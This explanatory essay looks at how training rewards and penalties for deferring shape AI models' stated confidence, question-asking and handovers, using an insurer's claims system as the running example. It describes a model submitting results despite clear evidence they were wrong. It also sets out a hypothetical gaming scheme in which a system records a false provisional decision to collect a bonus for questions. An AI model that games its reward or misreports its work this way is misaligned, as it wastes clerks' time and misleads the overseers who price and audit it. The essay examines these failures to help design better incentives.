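Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but a refusal earned zero, the same as a wrong answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a key fact missing. On one such set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell, most to near zero, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax.

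Shi and colleagues largely prevented this in another version of the training, in which a tenth of the problems were unanswerable and refusing those earned a point. The same model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. But the researchers didn't test answerable factual questions, so the model may have learned to refuse some of those too.

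The paper describes the trained models as confidently wrong, but it measured refusals rather than confidence, and at least two explanations fit the results. The models may have learned that refusing never earns reward, which would lower their threshold for answering. Or they may have come to believe that every question has an answer, since every problem in the standard training had one. In that case they would be overconfident on any question without an answer.

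*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence before and after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. The researchers tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, which could have justified some of that rise, so the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged how far confidence exceeded accuracy, counting only the overconfident groups. This excess grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

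Most of the overconfidence was there before training, though training made it worse. The result comes from one model and one small test, and the reward had no term for deferral. It shows what can happen when deferring is never rewarded, but not what a separate penalty for deferring would add.

Ma and colleagues offer a reason for the increase. Suppose a system pays a certain claim in 60% of its attempts and refuses it in 40%. If paying is right, each reward makes payment more likely, until the system pays in nearly every attempt. The paper proves that a model can maximize its accuracy by putting all its probability on a single correct response, although spreading the probability over several correct responses would score just as well. On new claims, the same tendency to concentrate on one answer can make the system nearly certain of a wrong one.

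This mechanism can operate without a penalty on deferral. If an insurer's system became more confident after training with a €20 charge for deferring, the insurer could blame the charge even though training for correctness alone would have had the same effect.

### Why the estimate might survive

An ideal reasoner would respond to a penalty for deferring by lowering only its threshold, the confidence it requires before acting without help, but training can also raise a system's estimate of its chance of being right. Both changes have the same effect on decisions, so a reward that depends only on decisions pushes equally hard on each. If the threshold and the estimate were each a single adjustable number, training that needed a total shift of 10 points would lower the threshold by 5 and raise the estimate by 5.

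Real networks have no such pair of numbers, and the split could be very uneven. If the system also uses its estimate to choose between paying and refusing claims, distorting the estimate could reduce reward on those decisions, which partly protects it. A uniform 5-point exaggeration would still preserve the ranking of claims, which is most of what an outside rule needs.

Stated confidence has less protection, because training for correctness alone neither rewards nor penalizes it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compares this training with rewards that depend on the stated confidence, in three small models. The models trained only for correctness were generally the most overconfident, even though exaggerating gained them no reward. When the reward combined the Brier score with a point for each right answer, Qwen2.5-3B became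 well calibrated and its accuracy hardly changed. On medium-difficulty problems from one mathematics collection, it got 74.8% right, compared with 75.5% after training for correctness alone.

The comparison also shows that a reward needs to do more than make honest reports optimal. Some of the rewards it tested do that but penalize overstating and understating confidence unequally. Under one of them, a system that is right 70% of the time loses 0.018 points on average by stating 90% instead of 70%, and 0.024 by stating 50%. Under the Brier score, it would lose 0.04 either way. A perfect optimizer would report 70% under both rewards, but in practice, rewards that were more lenient toward overstatement tended to make models more confident, except for one model that often formatted its mathematics answers incorrectly.

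None of these models could gain reward by deferring, so the comparison can't show the effect of penalizing deferral. It does suggest that such a penalty may matter less than whether models are rewarded for reporting their confidence accurately. Ma and colleagues reached a similar result by rewarding the reasoning and the confidence report separately, with each reward adjusting only its own part of the reply. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of training for correctness alone.

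The two studies found different effects of a combined reward on accuracy. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable drop with RLCR, which adds the Brier score to the reward for correctness. The comparison of reward functions found little difference with the same formula. Ma and colleagues used a larger model and harder problems, which may explain the discrepancy.

### What the network knows and what the model reports

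A model can greatly overstate its confidence even when its internal activity contains a good estimate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that predicts real events was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A probe of the model's internal activity was off by 4.4 percentage points on average, while its stated confidence was off by 9.3. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in a reasoning model that answered factual questions. Its stated confidence was too high, but a probe at the point where it began its answer was well calibrated.

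*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar split within longer calculations. A model's internal activity clearly showed when it was working from corrupted input, but this hardly affected its stated confidence, which worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final output looked plausible.

If a model already has information about whether its answers are right, training may only have to change how it expresses that information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalized confident errors. The model then gave many of its wrong answers low confidence instead of high. The changes appeared late in the network's processing, which suggested to the researchers that training had improved how the model expressed an existing signal.

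These studies make it plausible that penalizing deferral could inflate a model's reported confidence without changing its internal estimate. They compare probes with reports and show that the two can differ. But none of them compares probes before and after a penalty on deferral, so they don't show that a penalty would always leave the estimate unchanged.

### Confidence and readiness to commit

Alternatively, stated confidence may never have been purely an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence before any mention of abstaining. Each model was later shown its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know".

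Kumaran asked how well the earlier rating predicted whether a model would commit to its answer or withhold it, and whether the answer was correct. The measure for commitment is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen withheld one, and the measure for correctness compares right and wrong answers in the same way. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. On average, the ratings scored 0.16 higher for predicting commitment than correctness. Confidence calculated from the probabilities that a model assigned to its possible answers showed almost no such difference.

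This gap doesn't prove much by itself, because if a model commits whenever its estimate passes a threshold, the estimate will predict commitment better than correctness, since the model is sometimes wrong. So Kumaran took the four models that answered without first reasoning and removed from their ratings everything the answer probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted commitment, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49.

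Gemma 4 31B's internal activity showed the same split. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain with a score of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. The model abstained more often when Kumaran pushed its activity toward low confidence, along a direction specific to the stated confidence rating.

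Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. But a persistent misjudgment could produce much the same results. If a model wrongly judges an answer to be sound, that mistake will lead it to state high confidence and later commit to the answer, so its confidence can predict commitment without predicting correctness. The experiment therefore doesn't fully distinguish a report of readiness to commit from a sincere but mistaken estimate of correctness.

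Either way, an insurer that penalizes escalation during training could raise its system's stated confidence without changing how well the system tells good decisions from bad ones. The penalty makes the system more willing to commit, and its stated confidence may partly reflect that willingness. Kumaran didn't vary a penalty or train any model, so this prediction still needs a test.

### Doctors and advisers

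Doctors can be overconfident even without a penalty for referring. *Bold and Wrong* describes a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 118 American internists two easier and two harder cases to diagnose. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, and the doctors generally didn't seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases.

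The study shows how overconfidence can lead to under-deferral. It didn't test whether penalizing deferral makes doctors overconfident, because nobody charged them for asking for help. No study appears to have measured doctors' confidence with and without a penalty on referrals. The research on fundholding counted admissions, so it can't distinguish a higher threshold for referral from greater confidence.

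Research on paid advice is more relevant to this question. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned of the commission before assessing the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. This suggests that some advisers talked themselves into preferring the investment that earned them a commission, which is harder to do after having already judged the investments honestly.

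A doctor who loses money on each referral might similarly come to believe that a patient doesn't need one. This is plausible, but the result comes from investment advice, and doctors have professional training and can face lawsuits. It applies even less well to AI, because people who deceive themselves can take the money and still feel honest, whereas a training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Asking for a judgment before mentioning the penalty is still a useful precaution with both doctors and AI, which is another reason to ask a model for its confidence first.

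### Weighing the evidence

We can be fairly certain that making deferral unrewarding causes models to act more often. Shi and colleagues observed this in all four of their models, and in the experiments that varied the reward for abstaining, abstention changed in the expected direction. The simplest explanation is a lower threshold for acting, though those experiments didn't rule out a change in belief.

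Penalizing deferral in the prompt seems to have little effect on stated confidence, since the models that Wang and colleagues tested stated about the same confidence however large the penalty for an error. Penalizing it in training is riskier, because Ma and colleagues' result shows that confidence can exceed accuracy when only correctness is rewarded. However, that result can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

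Damani and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. The gap between their model's confidence and its accuracy was 37 points after training for correctness alone, and 31 points when abstaining earned half a point of reward in training. So penalizing deferral may well inflate stated confidence somewhat, but even if it caused the whole 6-point difference, removing the penalty would leave most of the gap.

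There is no good evidence that a penalty on deferral destroys the internal estimate, but hardly anyone has looked. Che and colleagues' collapsed model shows that behavior can change drastically while knowledge survives. However, the reward in that case encouraged deferral, and knowing an answer isn't the same as knowing how likely it is to be right.

### An experiment that would decide it

An experiment could settle the question by training copies of one model that differ only in the penalty for deferring. A right decision could score 1 point, a wrong one could lose 9, and deferring could lose 0, 1 or 2. Deferring would then score better than deciding whenever the model's chance of being right was below 90%, 80% or 70%, respectively. Another group of copies would train without any option to defer, to show how the rest of the training affects confidence. Each version would need several training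 runs because results can vary by chance.

Every copy of the model would state its confidence during training. Half the copies would earn nothing for doing so, and the other half would earn a separate reward based on how accurate their stated confidence was. The training would have to avoid dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which could hide the differences between the deferral penalties.

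After training, all the copies would rate their confidence in the same 2,000 decisions, which the original model had made about a set of claims before training. Since the decisions are fixed, an improvement in skill can't change how many are right. If 82% are right, that figure has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so an average confidence of 87% would clearly be too high. The copies would give these ratings before any prompt mentioned deferral, and the researchers would fit a new probe to each copy.

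The researchers need to test the threshold separately, and could do so with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's method of printing a probability of being right in the prompt. A copy that has become overconfident but kept its old threshold should respond to a printed 85% just as it did before. Removing the printed figure would then show the accuracy implied by the copy's behavior, which could reveal an inflated internal estimate that a new probe would miss.

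If the charge affects only the threshold, the measured threshold should fall from about 90% to 70% as the charge rises, while the copies' confidence ratings and probe results stay the same. If the charge makes the copies overstate their confidence, their ratings should rise with it. If it damages their internal estimate, the probes should become worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones, or the copies should act as if they were more accurate than they are. If the ratings rise only in the copies that earned nothing for them, an insurer could charge for escalation and still get usable ratings by rewarding their accuracy separately.

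## Agents that ask for help during a task

The claims system has so far made one decision per claim, and deferring has meant handing the claim over. An agent that takes many actions during a task can instead stop at any of them, ask a question and carry on with the answer. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, each user message led to about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

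Suppose the insurer's system now reads the invoices, looks up the policy, searches for earlier claims, works out the payment and writes to the customer. A dog has had operations on both knees, and the policy pays up to a limit for each treatment. If the system starts by counting the two operations as one treatment, it applies one limit instead of two, calculates the wrong payment and explains that payment in the letter. The system could prevent all these errors by asking the clerk how many treatments there were, but it would prevent none by asking the clerk to confirm a clearly printed total.

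### When the answer arrives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer loses by coming late. They gave agents 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, switched off the agents' ability to ask, and supplied the missing piece at a fixed point in the work. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a set of short tasks that involve using software tools, the agents solved these shares:

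| When the information arrived | Goal of the task missing | Source of the data missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Agents that learned their goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but agents that learned it 70% of the way through did little or no better than those that were never told. These figures come from only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of tasks, against 46% for those that never learned it. On simulated office work, it made no clear difference when agents learned the goal, perhaps because they rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

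Wasted work rose with delay in all three sets. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0% to 22%. Asking late is therefore less efficient than asking early, even if the person spends the same time answering.

### A flat charge for every question

Suppose a short question takes a clerk three minutes to answer, at a cost of €2. The system has a 60% chance of deciding the knee claim correctly without the answer and a 95% chance with it. Since a wrong decision costs €200, the answer is worth 35% of that, or €70. On another claim, asking about a blurred date would raise the chance from 88% to 95%, so that answer is worth €14. Asking the clerk to confirm the printed total is worth nothing.

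If the insurer charges the system €20 for every question, all three lose the same amount. The system should still ask about the knees, since €70 is more than €20, but it should no longer ask about the date, even though that answer is worth seven times the clerk's time.

A flat charge of €2 would fix this for an ideal reasoner, because the value of each answer is already counted in the errors it prevents. Training is less precise, because GRPO, the usual method, normally gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. If the system asks about both the knees and the printed total, training makes both questions more likely when it then decides the claim correctly and less likely when it gets the claim wrong.

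### Measuring whether agents ask the right questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a test in which agents can't succeed without asking for help. They added three to five *blockers*, gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing, to each of 300 tasks. Half the tasks are software repairs and half are database queries in SQL. Some blockers are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Others are ambiguities or contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

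Many blockers become apparent only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could read the tasks but not look at the databases, compared with 61% when it could do both. The agent asks questions through a tool that stands in for a colleague. The tool uses another language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

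The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two figures. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average stays close to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

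Ask-F1 can't replace a price, though. On a task with four blockers, an agent that resolves all four with eight questions scores 67%, and so does an agent that resolves two with two questions. Only the first agent can complete the task, because every blocker has to be resolved. Whether its four useless questions are acceptable depends on whose time they take.

The four models in the main experiment did far worse when they had to decide what to ask. The table shows the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts:

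| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, had to ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, had to ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

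The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked one or two questions per task, and more than half were relevant, but they missed most of the blockers, usually because they had formed a wrong belief and so saw no reason to ask. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, and only 36% were relevant. Claude sometimes submitted results despite clear evidence that they were wrong. This looks more like a low threshold for acting than overconfidence, which seems to fit the GPT models' errors better. The contrast is suggestive at best, because a language model sorted the failures into types and some types had only about 20 cases.

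Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed scores of 80 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 4 for GPT-5.3 Codex, apparently as percentages of tasks solved. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the table's, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 on the leaderboard but had 24 in the paper for both kinds of task combined. The leaderboard also doesn't show how many useless questions the leading models ask.

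Instructions can change an agent's behavior a great deal, but unpredictably. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same kind of task. It told the agents that they must ask, that they would fail if they didn't, and that finding hints in the existing code did not excuse them from asking. OpenAI's Codex then asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of tasks, up from 3%. Its best result with any wording was 15%. An insurer that switches agents would have to test its instructions again.

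### Rewards that tell questions apart

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earns 0.3 points for each question that targets a new blocker and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earns up to 1 point, equal to the share of blockers it found. The penalty for asking therefore depends on the question, and the final reward is smaller if the model left out questions it should have asked.

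Under this reward, in a task with four blockers, a question that hits one adds 0.55 points (0.3 plus a quarter of a point), and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected score if the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, so the reward encourages agents to ask quite freely. It still penalizes spam, because the agent that resolved four of five blockers with 50 questions would score −2.6. An agent that never asks scores zero, so if fewer than 15% of a model's early questions hit a blocker, training could push it toward never asking, much as a high error penalty can push a model toward refusing everything.

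The researchers trained separate models on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, precision and recall both rose. The models also solved more tasks, although solving them earned no reward. Training on either kind of task also improved Ask-F1 on the other, but by smaller amounts.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect what it can't resolve. The transfer supports this, but every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so a model could do well by learning that something is always missing. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would still ask for help on a task with complete instructions.

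Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, included clear requests in training. Their method, CIGAsk, uses questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and adds one of these amounts to the reward for a good answer:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let a be the chance that a request is ambiguous. Asking then earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average, and not asking earns −0.3a, so asking earns more when a is above one third. A developer could raise that threshold to one half by doubling the penalty for asking when the request is clear.

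This part of the reward doesn't depend on what the model asks. In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", received a rephrased version of the same request, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

CIGAsk rewards a question according to how much the reply helped. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The credit is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, kept within set limits. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the ratio is 3 and the credit is about 0.33. A question earns roughly zero credit if the reply only repeats the request.

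The researchers removed each part in turn from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions about financial tables. The last column scores how closely the final answers matched the correct ones, where 1 is perfect:

| Reward used in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| No bonus or penalty for asking | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
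| No credit for the reply | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |

The bonus and penalty mostly determined how often the model asked, and the credit made its questions more useful. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the fully trained model would ask questions on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be needless. Roughly that share is expected from a reward that favors asking even when the chance of ambiguity is only one third. If the questions went to a busy clerk, the penalty for asking on clear requests would need to be higher.

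GPT-4o simulated the user in these experiments and had the exact meaning of each request, which real users and clerks may not know. The results come from single training runs. An insurer would also need its own labels for which claims are ambiguous.

### Charging by what the answer changed

An insurer could try something simpler than CIGAsk. It records what the system would decide just before each question, and charges €20 only if the decision is the same after the answer. Assume that answers only ever turn wrong decisions into right ones. The answer about the knees then changes the decision 35% of the time, so the average charge for asking is 65% of €20, or €13. Subtracting each charge from the value of the answer gives:

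| Question | Real gain after €2 of clerk time | System's gain, flat €20 charge | System's gain, €20 if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treatment or two? | €68 | €50 | €57 |
| What is the blurred date? | €12 | −€6 | −€4.60 |
| Is the printed total right? | −€2 | −€20 | −€20 |

The new charge favors the question about the knees but still discourages the one about the date, because that answer changes the decision only 7% of the time and the system is charged the other 93%. The answer to a good question often confirms what the system was already going to do, so charging for every answer that changes nothing is too harsh unless the charge is small. A €2 charge would let the system ask about the date and still discourage the question about the total.

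The system could also game the rule, because it supplies the provisional decision that the insurer compares with the final one. If the insurer adds a €5 bonus for every answer that changes a decision, the system could record "refuse" on a claim it is sure to pay, ask the clerk something trivial and then pay. It would collect the bonus each time, and its questions would look excellent. Doing this on all 1,000 claims a day would waste €2,000 of clerks' time. The system doesn't have to plan this. Attempts that happen to start with a bad provisional decision earn more, so training makes them more common.

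A frozen copy of the system could supply the earlier decision instead, since training can't change what the copy decides. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy to score the model's questions, and Li and colleagues tested the effect of letting the model in training score its own. The model then asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its overall answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. They attribute the drop to scoring that shifted as the model changed, and didn't report behavior that looked like deliberate gaming, but a frozen copy is the remedy for both problems.

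A frozen copy still leaves two loopholes. The system could ask the clerk for something it could have found in the records, or ask "Should we pay this claim?" Either reply would make the right decision much more likely, so the system would earn high credit for moving its work to the clerk. The insurer should therefore also deduct credit for the time the clerk actually spends, and give none for information that was already in the file.

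### When to stop and hand over

An agent may also detect partway through a task that it is unlikely to succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a stopping problem, in which a small model either continues after each step or hands the task to a stronger model. The small model starts with its average success rate as its estimated chance of success, then raises or lowers the estimate as evidence comes in, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words. Past runs with known results show how much each signal should shift the estimate.

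A simple version of the rule compares handing over now with finishing the task alone. Let q be the stronger model's chance of being right, γ the cost of the handover, L the cost of a wrong answer, κ the cost of each further step, and n the number of steps left. The small model should hand over if its belief is below

q − γ/L + nκ/L

If the agent hands over to a clerk instead of the stronger model, q is 0.97, γ is €10 and L is €200. At the last step, n is zero and the threshold is 0.92, the same as in the single-decision case. With 20 steps left at €0.10 each, the threshold is 0.93, because handing over also saves the €2 those steps would cost.

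This version leaves out a third choice, which is to take one more step and then decide. The full rule includes that choice by working backwards from the last step, where no more evidence can arrive, and calculating at each earlier step whether handing over has a lower loss than continuing. In a simulation with 40 steps that each used little compute, the full rule's threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, when it jumped to 0.75. The simple rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the full rule, which also used less compute.

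Waiting another step in that simulation used only computing time. If a wrong early step spoils later work, as in the tasks Gulati and colleagues used, continuing is riskier, so the early thresholds should be higher.

The rule also depends on calibrated beliefs. Shaikh proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, the average extra cost is at most L times the average error in the belief. If the claims system's beliefs are off by 5 points on average, the insurer loses at most €10 per claim. The simulation tested overconfidence by making some of the tasks that the small model would fail look like successes. With 30% of them disguised, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and handovers fell from 47% to 37% although the system needed more of them. No threshold can separate the disguised failures from real successes, because the two look exactly the same to the system.

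Most of this evidence comes from simulations in which the information at each step follows the model's assumptions. In the one test with real models, a model with 1.5 billion parameters handed programming tasks to one with 7 billion. Two of three predictions held, including that handing over midway works better than finishing first and then deciding, at equal cost. But the test used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the full rule. The stronger model is also always available, unlike a clerk, who may have a queue.

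### What agents and users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest set of published field data, drawn from the company's own product, Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user), and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also approved actions automatically more often, which suggests they had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble.

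Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to ask for approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

Independent data are less favorable. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

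The two findings are compatible. If users interrupt only one turn in twenty, an agent can ask more often than that and still ask rarely. Anthropic also counted stops to gather test results or request passwords, so not every stop was a question about what the user wanted. The high rate of pushback doesn't prove that the agents asked too little, because a user may correct a plain mistake that no question would have prevented. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Neither study measured how often an answer changed what the agent did, which an insurer would need to know to price questions.

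## Checking and correcting the price in use

Once the claims system is running, clerks see the claims it escalates but not the ones it settles. A customer may complain if the system wrongly refuses a claim, but probably nobody notices if it pays €200 too much. The insurer can therefore know its escalation rate exactly and still have little idea how many errors the system makes in the claims it settles at the current price of deferral.

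The escalated claims can't fill this gap, because the system escalated them for being doubtful. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that when a bank approves payments automatically, its observations can't rule out that all of the current payments are fraudulent, or that none are, until someone checks them. The bank can narrow this range only by checking some payments and assuming a limit on how fast the error rate changes.

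### A random audit

The insurer can have clerks re-decide a random sample of settled claims. If clerks instead pick claims that look suspicious, they will miss mistakes the system made with high confidence. They shouldn't see the system's decision, which could sway them. Clerks also make errors, so a second clerk should review every disagreement. If the system is wrong on 2.5% of claims and the first clerk on 3%, they will disagree on about 5.4%.

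Suppose the system has settled 10,000 claims and the insurer can afford to audit 400. Half the audits go to claims just above the threshold of 92%:

| Stated confidence | Claims settled | Claims audited | Errors found | Error rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% to 94% | 1,500 | 200 | 30 | 15% ± 5 points |
| Above 94% | 8,500 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% ± 2.2 points |

The overall error rate is the average of the rows' error rates, weighted by each row's share of the settled claims: 0.15 × 15% + 0.85 × 2.5% = 4.4%, give or take 2 points. Dividing the 35 errors by the 400 audits would give 8.75%, which is far too high because doubtful claims make up half the sample but only 15% of the settled claims.

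The break-even error rate of 8% applies to each claim, and the claims in the first row are wrong 10% to 20% of the time. Settling one costs €30 on average, while a clerk would cost €16, so the insurer loses about €21,000 on those 1,500 claims. This loss doesn't show in the average error rate of 4.4% because the other 8,500 claims are much safer.

A plain random sample of 400 would have estimated the overall rate just as precisely. But it would have included only about 60 claims from the first row, so the estimate of that row's error rate would have had a margin of 9 points, and the insurer couldn't have ruled out a rate below 8%.

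Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this method works even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only sorts the cases into bands. They estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 exam questions from samples of 200. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size, but 4.6 points when they drew the same number of questions from every band, because some bands held very few questions. Two or three broad bands are therefore safer than many narrow ones.

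*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) combines targeted and random checks to find wrong labels in data sets. On three data sets, this combination needed 9% to 26% fewer checks than random sampling alone to reach a margin of 2 points.

Another language model could check the answers more cheaply, but people would first have to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Choi and colleagues calculated that using a model as the judge would save human labels in only 6 of 56 model pairings on the same exam. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct auditing. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly all of them looks accurate but finds few errors.

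### Why averages can point the wrong way

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which police search drivers from a blue group if they are at least 25% likely to be guilty, but drivers from a red group only if they are at least 30% likely to be. The police therefore treat the blue group more harshly. But if many of the blue drivers they search are obviously guilty, searches of blue drivers succeed more often on average, and it looks as if the police search red drivers on weaker evidence. Only the drivers near each threshold show what threshold the police use.

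The insurer should also check the claims that fell just below its confidence threshold. Clerks have already decided those claims, so the insurer only needs to record what the system would have done. If the system would have been right on 97% of the claims it escalated at 90% to 92% confidence, the insurer spent €16 on each of those escalations to avoid an expected loss of €6.

### Recalibrate, change the price, or both

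The insurer now needs two measurements. One is calibration near the threshold, which the audit provides. The other is the stated confidence at which the system switches from escalating to settling. The two together give the *effective threshold*, the real chance of being right at that switching point, which should be 92%. Each cell of this table gives the effective threshold and the remedy:

| Stated confidence | Switches at 89% | Switches at 92% | Switches at 95% |
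|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 89%: lower the price of deferral | 92%: change nothing | 95%: raise the price |
| 3 points too high | 86%: recalibrate and lower the price | 89%: recalibrate | 92%: recalibrate and raise the price |
| 3 points too low | 92%: recalibrate and lower the price | 95%: recalibrate | 98%: recalibrate and raise the price |

Two cells have an effective threshold of 89%, but they need different remedies. Three cells have the right threshold, 92%, but in two of them it is right only because two errors cancel out, so correcting just one error would make the decisions worse. Distinguishing 89% from 92% takes roughly 300 to 400 audited claims near the threshold, so the audit of 200 could detect only larger problems.

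The insurer can use the audited claims to correct the system's stated confidence. The correction changes decisions only if an outside rule uses the corrected figures, not if the model itself decides whether to escalate.

Recalibration also leaves the ranking of cases almost unchanged, so it helps only if the ranking is good. A poorly calibrated model can still rank cases well. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) compared two versions of a model that classifies medical images. The version whose confidence was off by 26 points on average separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than the version whose confidence was off by 8.

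After changing the price, the insurer has to measure the clerks again, because they will receive a different mix of claims. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people sorted images of galaxies that a model had deferred. They recognized 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They may have doubted their judgment after giving the same answer many times in a row. These were lay people who got no feedback, so trained clerks may do better. But if a new price sends clerks almost only claims they should refuse, their accuracy could fall, and the correct threshold would fall with it.

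### When overconfidence varies between kinds of case

Raising the threshold offsets overconfidence only if the exaggeration is the same for every kind of claim. Suppose the system's confidence is accurate for printed invoices but 6 points too high for handwritten ones, which make up a third of claims. The average exaggeration is 2 points, so the insurer raises the threshold to 94%.

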